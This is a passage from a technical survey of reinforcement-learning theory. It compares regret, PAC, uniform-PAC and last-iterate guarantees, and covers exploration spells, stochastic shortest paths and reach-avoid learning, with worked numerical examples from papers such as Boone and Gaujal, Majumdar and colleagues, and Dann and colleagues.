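Wang and Si prove this with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0 and 1. The policy mostly takes the action with reward 1, but before certain times it takes the other for a while. These stretches can be spaced so that their share of the run tends to zero while their total length grows without limit. For example, suppose the policy has taken about 2ⁿ/n bad actions by step 2ⁿ. It has then lost about 52,000 in reward by step 2²⁰ (about a million) and about 27 billion by step 2⁴⁰, but its average loss per step has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. The average loss keeps falling towards zero, so the policy is optimal by the average-reward criterion.

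Wang and Si define the transient value to tell such policies apart. For a single known MDP, it is the limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward minus Tρ*, or the lower limit if this difference keeps fluctuating. A policy that takes the bad action 500 times and then never again has a transient value of −500, while the policy with endless lapses has one of minus infinity. No policy's transient value can exceed the span, but it can be arbitrarily low.

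The transient value of a learner that must keep exploring also tends to minus infinity, so Wang and Si add a weight that shrinks as T grows. If regret grows no faster than √T times a logarithm, the total loss multiplied by T^(−0.6) tends to zero. With the same weight, the value of the policy with endless lapses still tends to minus infinity. A regret bound can therefore certify transient performance, which the average reward cannot.

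Wang and Si mainly study robust MDPs, where the designer knows a set of possible models and judges a policy by the worst of them. For this setting, they construct a policy whose transient value stays above a fixed limit of the order of the span. The policy runs in stretches of increasing length. In each stretch, it plays the optimal policy for the worst model while testing whether the data fit that model. If the test rejects the model, it switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the stretch. False rejections become rarer in later stretches.

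This is consistent with the lower bounds on regret because the benchmark is easier to match, being the best average reward in the worst model rather than in the true one. If the true model is the worst one, the policy was already designed for it, and if it is better, the reward lost to learning grows more slowly than the learner's advantage over the benchmark.

### Returning to exploration late in a run

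A learner with low total regret can still have bad stretches late in a run. Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, introduced the regret of exploration to measure these. It is based on the learner's expected loss over the T steps after it switches from an optimal policy to one that may take suboptimal actions. The measure is the limit of the worst such losses as the run goes on, so early losses don't affect it.

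In *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, Boone and Gaujal (2025) ran KL-UCRL, a variant of UCRL2 with a tighter set of plausible models. Long after the initial learning period, the algorithm still had stretches of suboptimal play, and these were getting longer.

The doubling rule causes this. Suppose the learner has taken a bad action 500 times in a billion steps and now adopts a policy that uses it again. Unless another count doubles first, the learner has to take the action 500 more times before it computes a new policy. The count grows roughly like the logarithm of time, so these spells of using the bad action get longer. For any fixed window length T, some spells eventually fill the whole window. Boone and Gaujal prove that the regret of exploration then grows in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. The theorem covers tasks in which every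 policy keeps visiting every state and the learner has to return to exploration infinitely often. It applies to UCRL2, REGAL, SCAL and EBF, and also to PMEVI-DT, even though PMEVI-DT has optimal total regret.

The total can stay logarithmic because the spells become rarer much faster than they become longer. Learner C's mistakes also became rarer, coming at episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but they stayed the same length.

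Boone and Gaujal's remedy changes only the rule for ending a phase. The learner ends a phase when a visit count has grown by a factor of 1 + f(t), where f shrinks towards zero, instead of when the count has doubled. With f(t) = 1/√t, a count of 500 at step one billion has to grow by only 0.016, so a single visit ends the phase.

Reconsidering early helps because the learner finds out much more from a few visits to a rarely tried action than from a few visits to one it has tried often. In a simplified version with one state, the optimistic estimate is the average reward plus a margin of about √(ln t / n), where t is the current step and n is the number of visits to the action. At step one billion, 100 more visits to an action with 500 lower the margin from 0.204 to 0.186. If the rewards are coin flips, chance moves the average by only about 0.008 over those visits, so the action soon stops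 looking attractive. For an action with 500 million visits, 100 more barely change the margin or the average.

With f(t) = 1/√t, KL-UCRL's regret of exploration grows only like log T, and its worst-case regret bound still grows like DS√(AT log T). Its regret on a fixed task may gain an extra factor of log log T. The improvement requires the learner to know in advance which transitions are possible, unless every action can lead from every state to every other. (The 2023 paper had proved a logarithmic bound only for deterministic tasks, with a test that needs much more computation.)

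The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no time after which the spells must be short. But in Boone and Gaujal's experiments, the spells were already much shorter in single runs of moderate length.

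## Regret bounds for reaching a goal while avoiding failure

In a stochastic shortest path problem, each episode begins in the same state and ends only when the learner reaches a goal state, as a car journey ends on arrival. UCBVI's episodes instead end after a fixed number of steps, and UCRL2's task never ends. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost, V*.

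### Episodes that may never end

*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) uses a task with two actions to show why the usual criteria fail here. Suppose that waiting costs 0.1 and leaves the learner where it is, while going costs 1 and takes it to the goal. Going is optimal, because the total cost of waiting forever grows without limit. But waiting has an average cost of only 0.1 per step, while always going, then returning to the start in one step at no cost, averages 0.5. An algorithm that minimizes average cost may therefore settle on waiting.

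Discounting can lead to the same mistake. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting forever costs 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, half the cost of going. Cutting episodes off after five steps also makes waiting cost 0.5. With a cut-off of more than ten steps, going would cost less than waiting, but in an unknown task the cut-off needed isn't known in advance.

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Going is proper and waiting is not. The theory usually assumes that at least one proper policy exists, which rules out dead ends. Even then, a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities may pick an improper policy, whose expected cost can be infinite. If regret used the expected cost of each chosen policy, one such choice would make it infinite, even if the learner gave up on the policy after ten steps. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore count the costs that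 the learner actually pays:

R(K) = (total cost paid in K episodes) − K·V*.

The regret is infinite only if some episode never ends. In a task with H steps per episode, a learner can lose at most H in each episode. A shortest-path task has no such limit, so even showing that the regret is finite after one episode requires a proof.

### Closing the gap for shortest paths

Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, UC-SSP, gives each policy a deadline. At the start of an episode, the learner makes an optimistic plan for the lowest total cost. If it misses the deadline, it ignores the costs and switches to whichever policy should arrive soonest, again with a deadline, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. If every cost lies between c_min and 1, the regret is

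Õ(DS√(ADK/c_min) + S²AD²),

where D is the expected number of steps to the goal from the worst state by the fastest route.

The minimum cost c_min matters because a policy with a low total cost can still take many steps. If every step costs at least 0.01, a policy with a total cost of 5 may take up to 500 steps, and errors in the learner's model accumulate over those steps. If some actions cost nothing, the learner might loop forever at no cost. Tarbouriech and colleagues handle zero-cost actions by adding a small artificial cost to every step when planning. This biases the plan, and the regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

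*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) restored the √K rate by using variance-based margins, as UCBVI does. With these margins, c_min affects only a term that hardly grows with K, so the artificial cost can be much smaller, about S²A/K per step. If the best proper policy takes at most T⋆ steps on average, this adds at most T⋆S²A to its cost over all K episodes. The leading term of the regret bound is B⋆S√(AK), where B⋆ is an upper limit on the best policy's expected cost from any state. With free actions, the algorithm has to know B⋆ to get this rate.

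They also proved that on some tasks every learner has expected regret of at least B⋆√(SAK)/1024, for much the same reason as in the earlier lower bounds. Suppose every step costs 1 and one action in each state is slightly more likely than the others to reach the goal. With only about K/(SA) successes per state-action pair, the learner can't detect a relative advantage of about √(SA/K), and missing it adds about that fraction of B⋆ to its regret in each episode.

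Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, removed the remaining factor of √S. Their algorithm divides each episode into intervals of H = 8T⋆ ln(8K) steps and treats each interval as an episode of a fixed-length task. If the learner hasn't reached the goal by the end of an interval, the algorithm adds a cost of 8B⋆ and starts the next interval from the learner's current state. With T⋆ = 20 and K = 1,000, an interval has about 1,440 steps. The best policy almost always reaches the goal within that time, and the added cost discourages the learner from waiting indefinitely.

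| Result | Leading term of the regret, without logarithms | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP (2019) | DS√(ADK/c_min) | every action costs at least c_min |
| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | B⋆S√(AK) | must know B⋆ if some actions are free |
| Cohen and colleagues (2021) | √((B⋆² + B⋆)SAK) | must know an upper limit on T⋆ |
| Lower bound | √((B⋆² + B⋆)SAK) | – |

The extra B⋆ under the square root matters only when B⋆ is below 1. It appears because the 2021 paper also allows random, unknown costs. A cost that is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 0.01 but a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the mean is hard to estimate relative to its size.

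Tarbouriech and others soon obtained a comparable bound without knowing T⋆ in advance. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues proved that, under general costs, no algorithm can achieve horizon-free regret, a bound that depends at most logarithmically on the length of the journey. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) also achieves the optimal rate, using posterior sampling instead of a search for the most favourable model. In posterior sampling, the learner plans with models drawn at random from its current beliefs about the task.

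### Scoring success instead of cost

A reach-avoid task succeeds if the learner reaches a goal state before any forbidden state. A robot might have to reach a loading bay without falling down a stairwell. Write v* for the highest success probability that any policy achieves and v_k for that of the policy in episode k. Majumdar and colleagues define the regret as

R(K) = (v* − v_1) + (v* − v_2) + … + (v* − v_K).

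Each term is an episode shortfall between 0 and 1.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives two examples of how maximising the probability of success differs from minimising a shortest-path cost. In the first, the learner's first action determines whether it reaches the goal with probability 1/2 or 3/4, and otherwise it ends up in a dead end. The second option is better, but neither is proper, so the task has no finite shortest-path cost. In the second example, both options reach the goal with probability 1, but one takes a single step and the other goes through a long chain of states, so a cost per step favours the direct route.

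If the learner can leave a dead end by taking a penalty, the expected cost is finite again, but the best policy may then depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose a careful route takes 50 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a risky one takes one step and succeeds half the time. Each step costs 1, and returning to the start after a failure adds a penalty of 20. The expected cost of reaching the goal is then (50 + 0.1 × 20)/0.9, or about 58, by the careful route and (1 + 0.5 × 20)/0.5 = 22 by the risky one. The careful route has the lower expected cost only if the penalty exceeds about 60, although its success probability is higher whatever the penalty.

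Discounted rewards can't replace the success probability either. The earlier example with a 20-step route and a one-step route showed one way this fails. Palasamudram and colleagues also cite a proof that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every task.

### One episode of Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani's algorithm

Majumdar and colleagues therefore optimise the success probability directly. Their learning algorithm takes as input the states and actions, the goal and forbidden states, and a lower bound on p_min. It also needs the set of possible transitions, because it adds to the forbidden set every state from which it can't reach the goal.

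At the start of an episode, the learner builds a set of plausible models, which Majumdar and colleagues call an interval MDP. For a state-action pair with n past visits, the set contains all transition probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies by at most

β = √(8S ln(2An/δ)/n)

in total. UC-SSP uses the same radius. With 17 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, β is about 0.43 after 10,000 visits and 0.15 after 100,000. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2, so a radius above 2 excludes nothing.

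The learner then runs extended value iteration, as UCRL2 does, but without rewards. Goal states start with value 1 and all others with value 0, and in each round a state's value becomes the highest plausible average value of the next state. The goal has the highest value, so the optimistic model may include a jump straight to the goal with probability up to β/2. After 10,000 visits to a state-action pair, this jump can have a probability of about 0.21 even if the learner has never observed it. The iteration stops when no value changes by more than the smaller of 1/(2t) and p_min^S, where t is the number of steps taken so far. With high probability, the resulting values are at least the true optimal ones, up to this tolerance. The actions that achieve them form the policy for the episode.

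The policy may still circle without reaching the goal, so the learner also sets a deadline. It modifies the optimistic model so that every forbidden state leads back to the start, then calculates the probability of not having reached the goal after n steps from the state where this probability is highest. The deadline H_k is the smallest n above 1 for which this probability is at most k^(−1/q), where q is a whole number above 1. The proof uses q = 2, so the threshold is 1/√k.

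If the optimistic model gave a 20% chance of reaching the goal at each step, the probability of not reaching it within n steps would be 0.8ⁿ. The deadline would be 11 steps in episode 100, where the limit on this probability is 0.1, and 21 steps in episode 10,000, where the limit is 0.01. With a 5% chance per step, the deadline in episode 10,000 would be 90 steps.

The learner follows its policy until it reaches the goal or the deadline passes. If it enters a forbidden state, it goes back to the start and continues the same episode with the same policy. These resets let the method work on MDPs that aren't communicating, where UCRL2's guarantee doesn't apply. An episode may therefore contain several failures, but the regret counts its shortfall only once, so it doesn't measure how many times the learner entered a forbidden state.

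### Fast and slow episodes

Majumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

8S√(8AKα ln(2AKα/δ)) + 2√K + ½α(1 + ln(Kα)),

plus three terms of order √(Kα) times the square root of a logarithm. Here α is the longest deadline in the first K episodes. It grows only logarithmically with K, though its limit depends on p_min and can be enormous. The regret therefore grows like √K up to logarithmic factors, which the paper's shorter statement, O(√K), omits.

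The learner sets the deadlines itself, so it always has the value of α and can evaluate the bound during the run. Majumdar and colleagues suggest stopping once the bound divided by K is small enough.

The proof splits the episodes into slow ones, which miss the deadline for reaching the goal, and fast ones, which meet it. Slow episodes add at most 1 each to the regret, so it is enough to count them. In the optimistic model, episode k is slow with probability at most 1/√k, and these probabilities add up to at most 2√K over K episodes, or 200 when K = 10,000. With q = 3 the deadlines would be shorter, but the sum would be about 1.5K^(2/3), or nearly 700.

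Slow episodes may be more common in the real task than in the optimistic model, but each step adds at most 2β to the probability of missing the deadline. K episodes contain at most Kα steps, and β shrinks like 1/√n, so the usual sum over visits gives a total increase of order S√(AKα), up to logarithmic factors.

A fast episode may include several failed attempts before the one that succeeds. The proof gives each attempt a score of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it ends in a forbidden state, and writes

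v* − v_k = (v* − score) + (score − v_k).

To bound the first difference, the proof replaces v* with the optimistic value, which is at least as high up to the small tolerance, and tracks this value through the attempt. At each step, model error accounts for at most 2β of the expected change in value, and the rest of the change is noise. When the attempt ends, the value equals the score, which is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a forbidden state. The first differences therefore add up to at most the sum of the model errors, again of order S√(AKα), plus noise.

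The second difference is only noise. For example, a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average to reach the goal. Their scores add up to 1, which equals 4v_k because v_k = 0.25. Over K episodes, the noise is of order √(Kα). Every episode has at least one attempt, so summing over attempts can only overstate the regret.

Majumdar and colleagues contrast their √K rate with a rate of K^(2/3) for UC-SSP under relaxed assumptions. This comparison is unfair to UC-SSP, because the slower rate comes from allowing zero-cost actions. Tarbouriech and colleagues still get √K if costs are positive and the learner can leave dead ends at a cost. The stronger argument for Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm is that it minimises regret in success probability, which UC-SSP doesn't do.

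### From temporal logic to reach-avoid

Reach-avoid tasks can also help with more complex goals expressed in linear temporal logic. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger forever and never enter the stairwell. No single visit to the charger completes this task, so there's no obvious goal state.

Majumdar and colleagues first translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the relevant facts about the run. Three states are enough for this robot: "at the charger", "elsewhere" and "has entered the stairwell", which is permanent. The run succeeds if the automaton is in "at the charger" infinitely often and in "has entered the stairwell" only finitely often.

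The next step is to pair each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. A map with 16 cells gives at most 48 pairs. These pairs are the states of a larger MDP, called the product. The robot's cell changes at random as before, and the automaton updates its state based on the new cell. The best policy in the product needs only the current pair to choose an action.

In the long run, the robot settles into an end component, a set of pairs in which it can stay forever while moving between all of them. If a component includes the charger but not the stairwell, some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 from any pair in it. The pairs in such components become the goal states and those in the other end components become the forbidden states, which leaves a reach-avoid task.

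The test that Majumdar and colleagues print is too strict because it rejects any component containing a state the robot may visit only finitely often. Suppose a robot must eventually leave the lobby for good, in a building where it can walk from any room to any other. The whole building forms one component, so the test rejects it, even though the robot could leave the lobby and stay out. The standard method first removes the states that the robot may visit only finitely often, then looks for components among the rest.

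Finding the components requires only the transition graph, which records which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the learner doesn't know the graph, it first finds a way to reach each state and tries every action there many times. Given a lower bound on p_min, it can then conclude with high confidence that a transition it has never seen is impossible. The regret theorem for temporal logic leaves out the losses from this preliminary stage, but including them wouldn't change the growth rate because the stage's length doesn't depend on K.

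Some such knowledge is unavoidable. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that a temporal-logic goal is PAC-learnable without extra information only if a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run has met it. This condition allows "reach the charger within 100 steps" but rules out "reach the charger eventually". A √K regret bound with a constant that depended only on the size of the MDP would contradict this result, because a policy picked at random from those used over enough episodes would then probably be close to optimal.

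### The gridworld tests

Majumdar and colleagues tested the reach-avoid algorithm on a small grid surrounded by walls. The agent can move in four directions, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Hitting a wall counts as failure. The main test used a six-by-six grid with 17 states: 16 open cells and a single state for all the wall cells. Over 10 runs with δ = 0.1, the average regret per episode fell quickly, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. The deadlines started very short, because the early optimistic models made the goal look close, and lengthened as the estimates improved.

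The experimenters assumed that the transition graph was known, because it has to be learned only once for a given system. In this grid, knowing the graph nearly solves the problem. A failed move leaves the agent in place and never pushes it into a wall, so any policy that heads for the goal through open cells succeeds with probability 1. Anyone with the graph could write down such a policy without running any trials. The test also omits cases where even the best policy sometimes fails, which are what distinguish reach-avoid tasks from shortest-path problems. A grid in which moves could slip sideways into a wall would have tested the method better.

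Majumdar and colleagues also compared their algorithm with ω-PAC, from *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi. On a four-by-four grid with only four open cells, the new algorithm's average regret fell much faster. They believe this is because their algorithm updates its policy as the estimates improve, while ω-PAC first collects enough samples.

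A second comparison used only the theoretical guarantees, for grids with 5 to 197 states and an assumed p_min of 0.01. The experimenters calculated how many episodes the new algorithm needs to guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.1, and how many ω-PAC needs to guarantee that at most a tenth of episodes have a shortfall above 0.1. The new algorithm needed fewer, especially on the larger grids, but the two targets aren't equivalent. A learner with a shortfall of 0.09 in 80% of episodes and 0.12 in the rest meets the first target but not the second. The count for the new algorithm also excludes any episodes spent learning the graph.

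### Later work on reaching and avoiding

More recent papers on such tasks prove other kinds of guarantees. Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and the value of other terminal states, which could include forbidden ones, at 0. It learns the remaining values from single transitions. The usual convergence proof needs a discount factor below 1 to shrink the errors. Chang and Bansal instead assume that every policy eventually ends the episode. If T is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all states and policies, an exact update multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T.

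Quasar stores one value and one visit count per state-action pair and doesn't need T or p_min as input. A variant that replays each episode backwards needed orders of magnitude fewer samples on standard benchmarks than the best earlier model-based method. But the guarantee is asymptotic and covers the greedy policy. The learner explores at a constant rate in a simulator, and doing so in the real task would usually make its regret grow linearly.

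Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, seek the lowest-cost policy that succeeds with at least a chosen probability. They prove that their algorithms converge with probability 1 to locally optimal policies. In simulated robot-control tasks, their method had lower costs and higher success rates than existing methods.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) treats reaching the goal and avoiding failure as separate requirements. Its learner maximises the probability of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of never entering a forbidden state above a threshold. Suppose the agent can stay where it is forever or make a move that leads to the goal or to a forbidden state, each with probability 0.5. Majumdar and colleagues' criterion favours moving. If the agent must avoid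 failure with probability at least 0.9, it can move in at most 20% of runs. It has to choose once, at the start, whether to move, because if it moved with a fixed positive probability at every step, it would eventually move in every run.

For this constrained problem, Wagner and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, B/ε² samples of each state-action pair are enough to get within ε of the optimum. B bounds the expected time before a run settles into states it keeps revisiting. This rate is optimal, but the samples come from a simulator that can start from any state, so the result does not bound losses during learning.

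If the agent must visit a state infinitely often, the number of samples needed rises to about 1/p + B/ε², where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. Suppose a robot circles in one room, and there may be a rare transition, with probability p, that takes it briefly past the charger. If the transition exists, the robot visits the charger infinitely often, and otherwise it never does. Telling these cases apart takes about 1/p samples, even if the tolerance ε is large.

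## Counting bad episodes, and which guarantees imply which

A PAC bound limits how many episodes can go badly, however long the learner runs. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In the definition that Dann and colleagues use, an algorithm is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε never exceeds a fixed limit that grows at most polynomially with S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Suppose the limit is 10,000 for ε = 0.02. If a hospital used the learner for a century, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 10,000 patients would get a treatment whose cure rate is more than two percentage points below the best. A regret bound that keeps growing can't guarantee this, because it allows more bad episodes as time goes on.

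Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret suits tasks where occasional mistakes are tolerable, while clinical trials and self-driving cars need a guarantee of a stated quality with a stated confidence. Steier defines PAC learning slightly differently, as a guarantee that the policy the learner outputs after N episodes is within ε of the optimum. The learner can use that policy from then on, so all its bad episodes fall within the first N. A limit on only the number of bad episodes doesn't restrict when they happen, so some of the hospital's 10,000 could come in year 90.

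For tabular tasks whose transitions vary by step, the best possible limit is about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the small task used earlier (S = 4, A = 10, H = 3), that is 108,000 episodes for ε = 0.1 and 10.8 million for ε = 0.01.

### Staying just inside the tolerance

A learner with a shortfall of 0.05 in every episode never exceeds ε = 0.1, so it satisfies any PAC bound for that tolerance. But it never improves, and its regret reaches 50,000 over a million episodes. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms are designed to behave this way, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the optimum.

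One can still get a regret bound from a PAC bound by charging H for each episode in the count and ε for every other episode:

R(K) ≤ H·N_ε + εK.

With H = 1 and a PAC limit of 1/ε², a learner with ε = 0.01 has regret of at most about 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 after a million episodes. Reducing ε raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two balance when ε is about K^(−1/3). The bound is then of order K^(2/3), compared with √K for UCBVI, but it holds only when K is about 1/ε³. After a billion episodes, the regret of the learner with ε = 0.01 may be about ten million. Dann and colleagues show that this conversion can't be improved, because a learner may do as badly as possible in as many episodes as the PAC limit allows and lose exactly ε in all the others.

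### Small regret with endless bad episodes

A regret bound doesn't imply any PAC bound, as learner C shows. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives a similar example, a learner with a shortfall of 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square, so its regret over K episodes is at most √K. Dann and colleagues generalise this example to any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. Their learner makes one mistake of size ε each time the bound has risen by another ε.

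A low-regret algorithm can still be a component of a different algorithm that is PAC, as He and colleagues note. One way is to use Jamieson's method of picking a past policy at random, with repeated runs and a test, and then play the chosen policy forever. A regret of H√(SAK) leads to a PAC limit of about SAH²/ε² episodes. But the new algorithm has stopped learning, so it may lose up to ε per episode and no longer has low regret. Steier writes that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back to PAC guarantees, but this is true only in the sense that the new algorithm has the guarantee.

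### Why a finite count conflicts with low expected regret

UCB1's expected regret grows only logarithmically, but UCB1 never stops testing the worse treatment. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret at all times and, for small enough ε, a finite PAC bound on every two-armed bandit.

The proof compares two tasks. Treatment 1 cures 55% of patients in both, while treatment 2 cures 50% in the first task and 60% in the second. If ε is below 0.05, every use of treatment 2 in the first task is a bad episode. So if the PAC limit is N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner gives treatment 2 to at most N patients in the first task, however long it runs.

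In the 60% task, the same learner can tell the two tasks apart only through the patients who get treatment 2. For each of these patients, a failure is 0.8 times as likely as in the 50% task (0.4 against 0.5), and a cure is more likely. Any record with at most N such patients is therefore at least 0.8^N times as likely in the 60% task as in the 50% task. With δ = 0.05 and N = 50, the learner gives treatment 2, the better one here, to at most 50 patients with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8⁵⁰, about one in 74,000. In such a run it loses 0.05 cures per patient for ever, so its expected regret grows by at least one cure for every 1.5 million patients. A larger N slows this growth, but it remains linear. To avoid linear growth, the learner must keep testing treatment 2 for ever, which produces infinitely many bad episodes in the 50% task.

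The conflict matters only for runs of unlimited length. If the number of episodes K is known, setting δ = 1/K keeps the expected regret low, as with Jamieson's bound for bandits.

It also depends on how one scores a learner that acts at random. Dann and colleagues' policies assign one fixed action to each state and step, so in a bandit, choosing a bad policy is the same as taking a bad action. Suppose instead a doctor gives patient k a random treatment with probability k^(−1/3), and otherwise the treatment with the better record. The random tests become rare but never stop, and the expected regret grows like K^(2/3). With cure rates of 60% and 40%, the policy's shortfall at patient one million is only 0.001 if the better treatment has the better record, and the shortfall eventually stays below any given tolerance. This learner has both a finite PAC bound and sublinear expected regret if we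 score its policies, but it makes infinitely many bad choices, as the theorem requires, if we score the treatments that patients actually receive.

Low regret with high probability doesn't imply low expected regret either. Dann and colleagues imagine a learner that plays a suboptimal policy forever with probability δ and otherwise plays an optimal one. With δ = 0.05 and a shortfall of 0.5 per episode, its regret is zero in 95% of runs, but its expected regret after a million episodes is 25,000. A bound on expected regret does give a high-probability bound, through Markov's inequality, but a weak one. For any given K, the regret is at most 20 times its expected value with probability at least 95%. For a failure probability of one in a million, the factor is a million, whereas the usual high-probability bounds depend on δ only through log(1/δ).

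### One bound for every tolerance

Dann and colleagues' remedy is the uniform-PAC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits the number of bad episodes for every tolerance ε at once. The learner no longer takes ε as an input, so it can't stop when it reaches a chosen tolerance.

In a run where the bound holds, the shortfall tends to 0, because only finitely many episodes exceed any given ε. The bound also limits regret. An episode with shortfall 0.3 exceeds every tolerance from 0 to 0.3, so its shortfall equals the length of the range of tolerances that it exceeds. Adding this up over K episodes gives

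R(K) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min(K, N(ε)) dε,

where N(ε) is the uniform-PAC limit for tolerance ε. The minimum appears because at most K episodes have taken place. If N(ε) = C/ε², then K is the smaller of the two for ε below √(C/K), and this range contributes √(CK). The remaining tolerances contribute at most √(CK) more, so the regret is at most 2√(CK).

With C = 1 and a million episodes, the bound is 2,000, a tenth of the bound from the single tolerance of 0.01. The earlier bound was looser because it counted every episode with a shortfall above 0.01 at the maximum loss. The uniform bound allows 10,000 episodes above 0.01, but only 100 above 0.1 and four above 0.5. Learner B, whose shortfall in episode k is 1/√k, comes close to these limits.

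### How UBEV stops retrying bad actions

No algorithm known in 2017 had a uniform-PAC bound. The existing PAC algorithms eventually stopped using new data, so they could not meet ever smaller tolerances. UCRL2 and UCBVI have the opposite problem. The logarithm in their margins keeps growing, so they keep retrying neglected actions for as long as they run.

Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, plans backwards from the last step as UCBVI does, but its margin depends only on how often the learner has tried the action in that state at that step:

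φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n), for n of at least 3.

At step h, the learner adds φ to the estimated reward and (H − h)φ to the estimated value of the next state.

For an unlimited run, the margin has to be valid for every n at once, but Hoeffding's inequality covers only one value of n. A simple fix is to allow an error probability proportional to δ/n² at the nth visit. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the resulting margins are of order √(ln n / n), which would already be enough for a uniform-PAC bound. UBEV's margins are narrower because an average over 1,000 visits is nearly the same as one over 1,001, so it is enough to control the average once each time n doubles. There have been about log₂ n doublings by visit n, and allowing an error probability proportional to δ/j² at the jth doubling replaces the 2 ln n in the margin with 2 ln ln n. The law of the iterated logarithm,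 a classical theorem about how far running averages stray from the true mean, implies that no margin valid for all n can shrink at a faster rate.

In the small task with δ = 0.05, an action tried 1,000 times has a margin of about 0.12, which stays the same until the learner tries the action again. UCB1's margin for an action tried 1,000 times keeps rising with the step count. It is 0.17 at step one million and 0.24 at step one trillion.

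For small ε, UBEV's uniform-PAC bound is SAH⁴/ε² up to constants and logarithms, a factor of H above the best possible. The integral above converts this into a regret bound that grows like H²√(SAK), a factor of √H above the lower bound.

Dann and colleagues also compared algorithms on random tasks with three actions, ten steps and 5, 50 or 200 states. UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed from it essentially only in how fast its margins shrank. Several older PAC algorithms collect data for a set period before changing their policy. Dann and colleagues had to shorten this period by a factor of 1,000 for two of them and a million for a third. Otherwise, they wouldn't have changed their policy once in ten million episodes, even with five states.

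Jiafan He and colleagues extended uniform-PAC bounds to tasks with too many states for a table, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. Earlier methods fit one estimate to all k past observations, so their margin depends on log k. The new algorithm, FLUTE, instead sorts the observations into levels by how uncertain the learner was about each action when it took it. Each level holds only finitely many observations, so its margin need not grow with k. FLUTE computes an optimistic estimate from each level and uses the lowest. Its uniform-PAC limit is about d³H⁵/ε².

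### Limiting every single episode

A uniform-PAC learner may still play a very bad policy late in a run. If the bound allows four episodes with a shortfall above 0.5, one of them could come after ten billion good episodes. Liu and colleagues' last-iterate guarantee rules this out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in every episode k is at most F(δ, k), which eventually decreases like a negative power of k.

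The best possible rate for the shortfall is 1/√k, apart from logarithms. If the shortfall in episode k were at most c/k^0.6 on every bandit, the regret over K episodes would sum to at most 2.5c·K^0.4. For large K, this contradicts the lower bound of order √K for the hardest bandits.

A guarantee that the shortfall shrinks at the best rate implies all the high-probability guarantees so far. If the shortfall in episode k is at most 1/√k, it can exceed ε only in the first 1/ε² episodes, and the regret after K episodes is at most 2√K. Slower rates imply weaker guarantees. If the limit is k^(−1/4), the shortfall may exceed 0.1 in up to 10,000 episodes instead of 100, and the regret after a million episodes may reach about 42,000 instead of 2,000.

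Liu and colleagues prove that a simple method called successive elimination achieves the best rate on bandits. The learner plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good when its average plus a margin falls below another arm's average minus that arm's margin. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the margin after n plays of each is √(ln(160n²)/(2n)). If the margins are valid, any arm still in play has a true mean within four margins of the best arm's. In a trial of two treatments, any treatment still in use after 100,000 patients would then have a cure rate within about 6.5 percentage points of the best, and after ten million, within 0.8 points.

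For cure rates of 60% and 40%, the learner drops the worse treatment after giving it to at most about 4,370 patients, losing up to 874 cures. UCB1's regret bound doesn't reach 874 until about three billion patients. Liu and colleagues expect this pattern in general, with optimistic algorithms losing less at first and more in the long run. But in up to 5% of runs, elimination's margins may fail and the learner may drop the better treatment and never test it again, a risk UCB1 avoids. Elimination's expected regret may therefore grow linearly, as Dann and colleagues' theorem predicts.

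Optimistic algorithms with log k in their margins can't have a last-iterate guarantee that tends to 0, because they pull every bad arm infinitely often, and each time the shortfall is again that arm's full gap.

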